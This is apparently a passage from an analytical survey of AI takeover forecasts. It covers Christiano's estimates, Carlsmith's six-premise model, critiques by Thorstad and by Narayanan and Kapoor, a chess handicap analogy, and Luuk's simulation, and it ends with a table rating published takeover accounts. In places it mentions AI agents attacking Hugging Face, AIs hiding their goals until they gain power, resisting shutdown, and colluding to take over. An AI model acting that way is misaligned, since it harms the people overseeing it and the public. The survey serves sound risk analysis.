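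- **One in three** is his estimate of the chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports this figure, which describes an ability and not a takeover.

If a takeover within a year would require that kind of superintelligence, Christiano's estimates imply that the superintelligence has roughly a 30 percent chance of leading to one in that time. A risk of 10 percent in the first year and 50 percent over three years implies an average risk of about 25 percent in each of the next two years, provided no takeover has already happened. Both calculations are rough, because the original estimates do not all make the same assumptions about what companies will do.

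Christiano's forecast is far higher than the survey medians, and the different definitions explain only part of the gap. A takeover would not have to kill everyone, so it should be more likely than extinction. But the 2023 survey also counted severe disempowerment, and even its highest median was 10 percent with no time limit. Christiano was speaking three years later, after the Hugging Face attack and METR's study of Anthropic. His is also only one person's forecast, and it is not independent of the AI Futures Project's, since both followed METR's study.

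Christiano has explained his reasoning about mechanisms in more detail than a survey allows. He told Patel that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of competing with or controlling it. He also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The first claim is more disputed because it implies that an AI could learn to outmanoeuvre governments without real-world practice.

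He proposes that companies pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence halfway through an intelligence explosion, and American companies would no longer feel able to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

Mowshowitz, who also wants more time, is less pessimistic about the coming year. He considers it realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass a point of no return in 2027, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. He distinguishes this from the moment when AIs are visibly in charge, which could come later. If it does, people could lose their last chance to stop a takeover before most of them knew it was under way.

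## What a rigorous account would have to state

Forecasts like Christiano's give one probability for a takeover as a whole. Many critics care more about the steps behind that number, and they complain that published arguments omit the most important ones.

### The steps that critics find missing

Thorstad objects that takeover arguments show only that power would be useful to many agents. They don't show that a wide range of agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. In Thorstad's view, Turner and colleagues' power-seeking theorem mainly supports a later step, by giving a reason to think that an AI already trying to disempower people would resist shutdown. To show that an AI would try to disempower people in the first place, an author would have to make assumptions about how the system is built, how it learns and what it trains on.

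A takeover might not require a wide range of agents to want total control, since one sufficiently capable system could be enough. But if only one system in a thousand wanted total control, the other 999 might help people stop it, and anyone making the argument would have to explain how that one system could still win.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor find a different gap in the argument. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but dispute that capability turns into power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that organisations usually make a system prove itself on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them "as quickly as possible" would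 never get to run a factory. A system might hide its goals until it has power, but they regard this as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect the deception.

The events of 2026 count partly against this. OpenAI's staff noticed warning signs in May, but these did not lead to the immediate redesign that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Their analysis also omits military AI, although several takeover scenarios depend on armed forces handing control to AI. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, disputes six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI without aligning it.

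Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence on misaligned power-seeking found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in the goals people set them, and strong conceptual arguments that they might seek power. But it found no public example of an AI system seeking power because its goals were misaligned. Hadshar called the evidence concerning but inconclusive, and thought it hard to be extremely confident either way. The agents that later attacked Hugging Face are a limited example, but there is no comparable evidence for the steps that follow.

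### What chess can show

Yudkowsky's main reply to demands for detail is a comparison with the chess engine Stockfish, which we can predict will win even though we can't predict its moves. But the prediction about chess rests on a great deal of evidence. Engines and people have played many thousands of games under fixed rules, with equal forces and every piece in view, and chess ratings based on the results convert a difference in skill into an expected score.

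Games with a handicap show how skill trades against resources. The developers of the engine Leela Chess Zero trained a version to play without its queen. It beats many strong club players, especially in fast games, but a grandmaster with time to think can beat it. If D is the engine's lead in rating points and H is the number of points that the missing queen costs it, the usual rating formula gives:

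expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − D)/400))

Suppose that H is 1,500, although in practice it varies with the opponent, since a grandmaster makes better use of an extra queen. The engine's expected score is then 85 percent against a club player rated 1,800 points below it, but 5 percent against a grandmaster rated 1,000 points below it. Knowing that the engine is the better player is therefore not enough to tell whether it is a strong favourite or almost certain to lose.

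A real conflict would differ from chess in ways that help both sides. An AI could gain resources during the conflict by earning money or running more copies of itself, while a chess player can regain a lost queen only by promoting a pawn. But people could cut off the AI's compute, call on other AIs or change the rules, which a chess player can't do. Each side would also lack some of the information it needed, however intelligent it was.

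Narayanan and Kapoor think people draw the wrong conclusions about AI in general from games. In their view, machines dominate chess largely because it rewards fast calculation, which matters much less in most real work. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI raised more donations than professional canvassers. This is some evidence against the prediction about persuasion but does not refute it, because people often give to charity voluntarily. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised an earlier test for this reason.

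### Multiplying six premises

A second way to make the argument more exact is to divide it into premises and put a probability on each. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) uses six premises and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones are true. The table shows Carlsmith's estimates and those of three reviewers of the report: Kokotajlo, Thorstad and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who writes about AI and national security.

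| Premise | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build powerful AI agents at a feasible cost | 65% | 25% | 77% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 40% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Some misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 65% | 90% | 30% |
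| This grows into the disempowerment of all humanity | 40% | 20% | 95% | 0.5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 0.5% | 65% | 0.00002% |

Carlsmith's overall estimate comes from multiplying the six:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 percent

The table shows that Kokotajlo and Thorstad nearly agreed on whether powerful agents would be possible, but their estimates of whether misaligned agents would go on to disempower humanity differ by a factor of 190. That premise covers most of what happens after an AI first tries to gain power, including how rivals and governments respond. Because each gave a single number for it, their estimates do not show which part of the conflict they expected to go differently.

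Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 percent in 2022. The original figure also depended partly on doubts that now look less important, since companies already sell capable agents and compete to build better ones. If the first two premises were certain and nothing else changed, the product of the premises' probabilities would be 9.9 percent.

According to the Alignment Newsletter, Carlsmith treated his 5 percent estimate as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could also happen in ways that violate one of the premises. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares called the figure much too low and gave his own estimate of at least 77 percent.

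Soares and Kokotajlo both worried about what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People who split an event into many stages are often reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100 percent, so the product of their estimates is too low. They may also overlook other routes to the same result. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44 percent, well below the 65 percent he gave overall.

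### Asking whether the safeguards fail

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start from the other end and ask what could save humanity. They describe four possibilities:

1. Technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
2. People ban the research that would make it so.
3. Extremely powerful AI has goals that do not lead it to destroy humanity.
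4. People can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

Any one of these safeguards would be enough, so AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. If each has a 90 percent chance of failing, given that the ones before it failed, the chance of destruction is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. If each has a 50 percent chance, it is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. Someone can therefore reach a fairly low estimate of the risk by giving each safeguard even odds, and a high one by being moderately pessimistic about each.

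This structure makes the optimist's assumptions easier to see, but it leaves out how an AI would overcome human opposition. An estimate of a 90 percent chance that people fail to disable a dangerous system may combine beliefs about how well the system can hide, how many copies of it exist and how quickly governments would act.

Optimistic arguments can also depend on several claims all being true. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to be more than 90 percent confident in all the claims behind an optimistic view, which leaves at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. MacAskill replied that the book argues for something much stronger than a 10 percent risk. Both points are fair, because doubts about an optimistic argument can justify taking the risk seriously without showing that disaster is likely.

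### How dependence changes the totals

Both calculations can go badly wrong if the probabilities depend on one another and the person estimating them does not allow for this. Suppose that AI might turn out to be either hard or easy to control, with equal probability. If it is hard, each of Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's safeguards has a 90 percent chance of failing. If it is easy, each has a 10 percent chance. Averaged over the two cases, each safeguard still fails half the time, but the chance that all four fail is:

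(0.5 × 0.9⁴) + (0.5 × 0.1⁴) ≈ 0.33, or 33 percent

That is five times the 6 percent that would result if the four failed independently. If they always failed together, it would be 50 percent. With a 90 percent failure rate for each, the chance that all four fail would be 66 percent if the failures were independent and 90 percent if they always happened together.

The probabilities in Carlsmith's calculation assume that earlier premises are true, but people find it difficult to imagine a world where they are. To estimate the chance of full disempowerment, for example, they have to assume that misaligned agents have already caused serious harm by seeking power. That harm could mean that people are bad at controlling the agents. If the chance of full disempowerment were therefore 80 percent instead of 40, the overall probability would double to about 10 percent. Alternatively, the harm might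 alarm governments into acting. If that lowered the chance to 20 percent, the overall probability would halve to about 2.6 percent.

Later steps can also affect earlier ones. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an AI's reasons to attempt a takeover depend partly on its chance of success and on its attitude to what it would have to do along the way. If so, better defences would reduce both the chance that an attempt succeeds and the chance that the AI makes one. An author who treats motive and ability as separate would miss the second effect.

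### An attempt to write out the conditions

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) gives an unusually explicit list of what a fast takeover would require. A superintelligent agent must exist. It must already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly, and it must quickly turn that knowledge into control over the world. The knowledge and control must together be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the agent must then use them quickly. "Fast" means between minutes and a couple of weeks.

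Luuk allows that an agent might start with enough knowledge, gain it quickly in a purely digital field, or need slow physical experiments. If it needs those experiments, the fast route fails however intelligent the agent is.

Luuk also simulates how much intelligence would help. An agent with intelligence β, between 0 and 1, picks a useful idea to test with probability β, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of all ideas are useful, its chance of picking a useful one is:

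β + (1 − β)r

If r is 0.1, an agent with a β of 0.9 picks a useful idea 91 percent of the time, and one with a β of 0.1 does so 19 percent of the time, so the first makes progress about 4.8 times as fast. As useful ideas become rarer, this advantage rises towards a limit of 9, the ratio of the two values of β. Even an agent that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time in the simulated physical field, compared with 9.4 in the digital one, where each test took a hundredth of the time. Requiring authorisation for some actions cut the smarter agent's advantage in the digital field from 8.6 to 2.8.

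The ceiling follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. In the simulation, a smarter agent can choose better tests but cannot invent quicker ones, as real researchers sometimes do. The simulation also treats obstacles as fixed delays, so nobody notices the agent and responds. The results are therefore weak evidence about how fast a real AI would progress. But the assumptions are clear enough for someone else to change them and rerun the simulation, which is seldom possible with a verbal argument.

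### Six requirements

These disputes suggest six things that a rigorous account of an AI takeover would have to state.

1. **A starting position.** An author should say what compute, money, access and permissions the AI has at the outset, and what everyone else has. The chess games without a queen show how much depends on this.
2. **A measurable ability for each step.** "Superintelligent" is too vague to test. TakeOverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding* ties a takeover story to a list of dangerous capabilities and tracks progress towards them. It also claims that such scenarios become possible once AIs have those capabilities, which does not follow unless the list is complete and the tests resemble real conditions.
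3. **Quantities and times.** How many copies, how much money and how many months would each step take? Physical projects can be very slow. The F-35 fighter, for example, took about 15 years to go from initial design to large-scale production. An author who expects AI to do such things in weeks should say which delays would disappear. Some quantities are also hard to establish, since, as Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.
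4. **Opponents who respond.** Companies, governments and other AIs should be able to notice the AI's actions and change their own. It is not enough to show that the AI could overcome defences that never change.
5. **Alternative routes.** An account should say which steps are essential and which have substitutes. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the standard argument in this way, with several possible reasons why badly motivated AI systems could take control, of which only one has to be true. The author should also say what the routes have in common, because a single safeguard might block them all.
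6. **Observations that would count against it.** An account that fits both rapid and slow progress, and both obedient and disobedient AI, gives nobody a reason to change their mind.

Sceptics should meet the last requirement too. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argued that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or misalignment too severe to fix, and that progress had followed smooth trends with no sign of acceleration. METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled weakens the claim about acceleration, though nobody has observed self-sustaining improvement. The absence of a completed takeover is much weaker evidence, because both believers and sceptics would expect none so far.

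Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. That figure reflected imprecise measurements, and later ones settled the question. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, both sides should be able to name the measurements that would help to settle whether the risk of catastrophic misalignment is real.

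### How the published accounts compare

The table applies the six requirements to the main arguments, scenarios and models. "Yes" means the account is specific enough for someone else to check or challenge. "Partly" means the account is general or covers only some of the steps.

| Account | Starting position | Measurable abilities | Quantities and times | Responding opponents | Alternative routes | Observations against it |
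|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence (Omohundro, Bostrom) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Karnofsky's argument from numbers | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Carlsmith's six premises | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Bostrom's four phases | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
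| Christiano's 2019 account | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| *AI 2027* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Cotra's swarm | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Standard growth equation | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Luuk's conditions | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |

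No account is rated "yes" for including opponents who respond, though *AI 2027* comes closest. The self-improvement models do best on observations that would count against them, since measurements could show that returns to research are too low for acceleration. But they stop before any conflict begins, so confirming one would support only the early steps of a takeover argument.

Instrumental convergence scores low partly because Omohundro and Bostrom used it to explain why an AI might seek resources, not to describe a takeover from start to finish. An author could combine it with a growth model and a scenario, but would have to check that all three assume the same kind of AI. A system that maximises one open-ended goal, a collection of research agents, and a trusted adviser to governments may behave very differently from one another.

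### Why some authors leave out detail

Some of the missing detail would be dangerous to publish, because a full account of how an AI could defeat a country's defences might also help a person attack them. In 2011, Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information causes harm. A realistic scenario can create such a hazard even if its author only wants to warn people.

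Authors may also worry that readers will treat one example as the whole argument and decide they are safe once someone finds a flaw in it. But when an author leaves out detail, readers cannot easily tell whether the author has withheld a missing step or never worked it out. Clara Collier, for example, complains in *More Was Possible*, her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, of premises that the book does not fully explain.

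Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy as well, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's report showed.

Authors can meet most of the six requirements without publishing how an AI would carry out each step. They can state what level of ability a step needs, how long it would take and which defences would stop it. For the parts that must stay private, independent specialists could examine the reasoning and publish their conclusions, including any disagreements. Readers would still have to trust the specialists, but they would know which steps had been checked.
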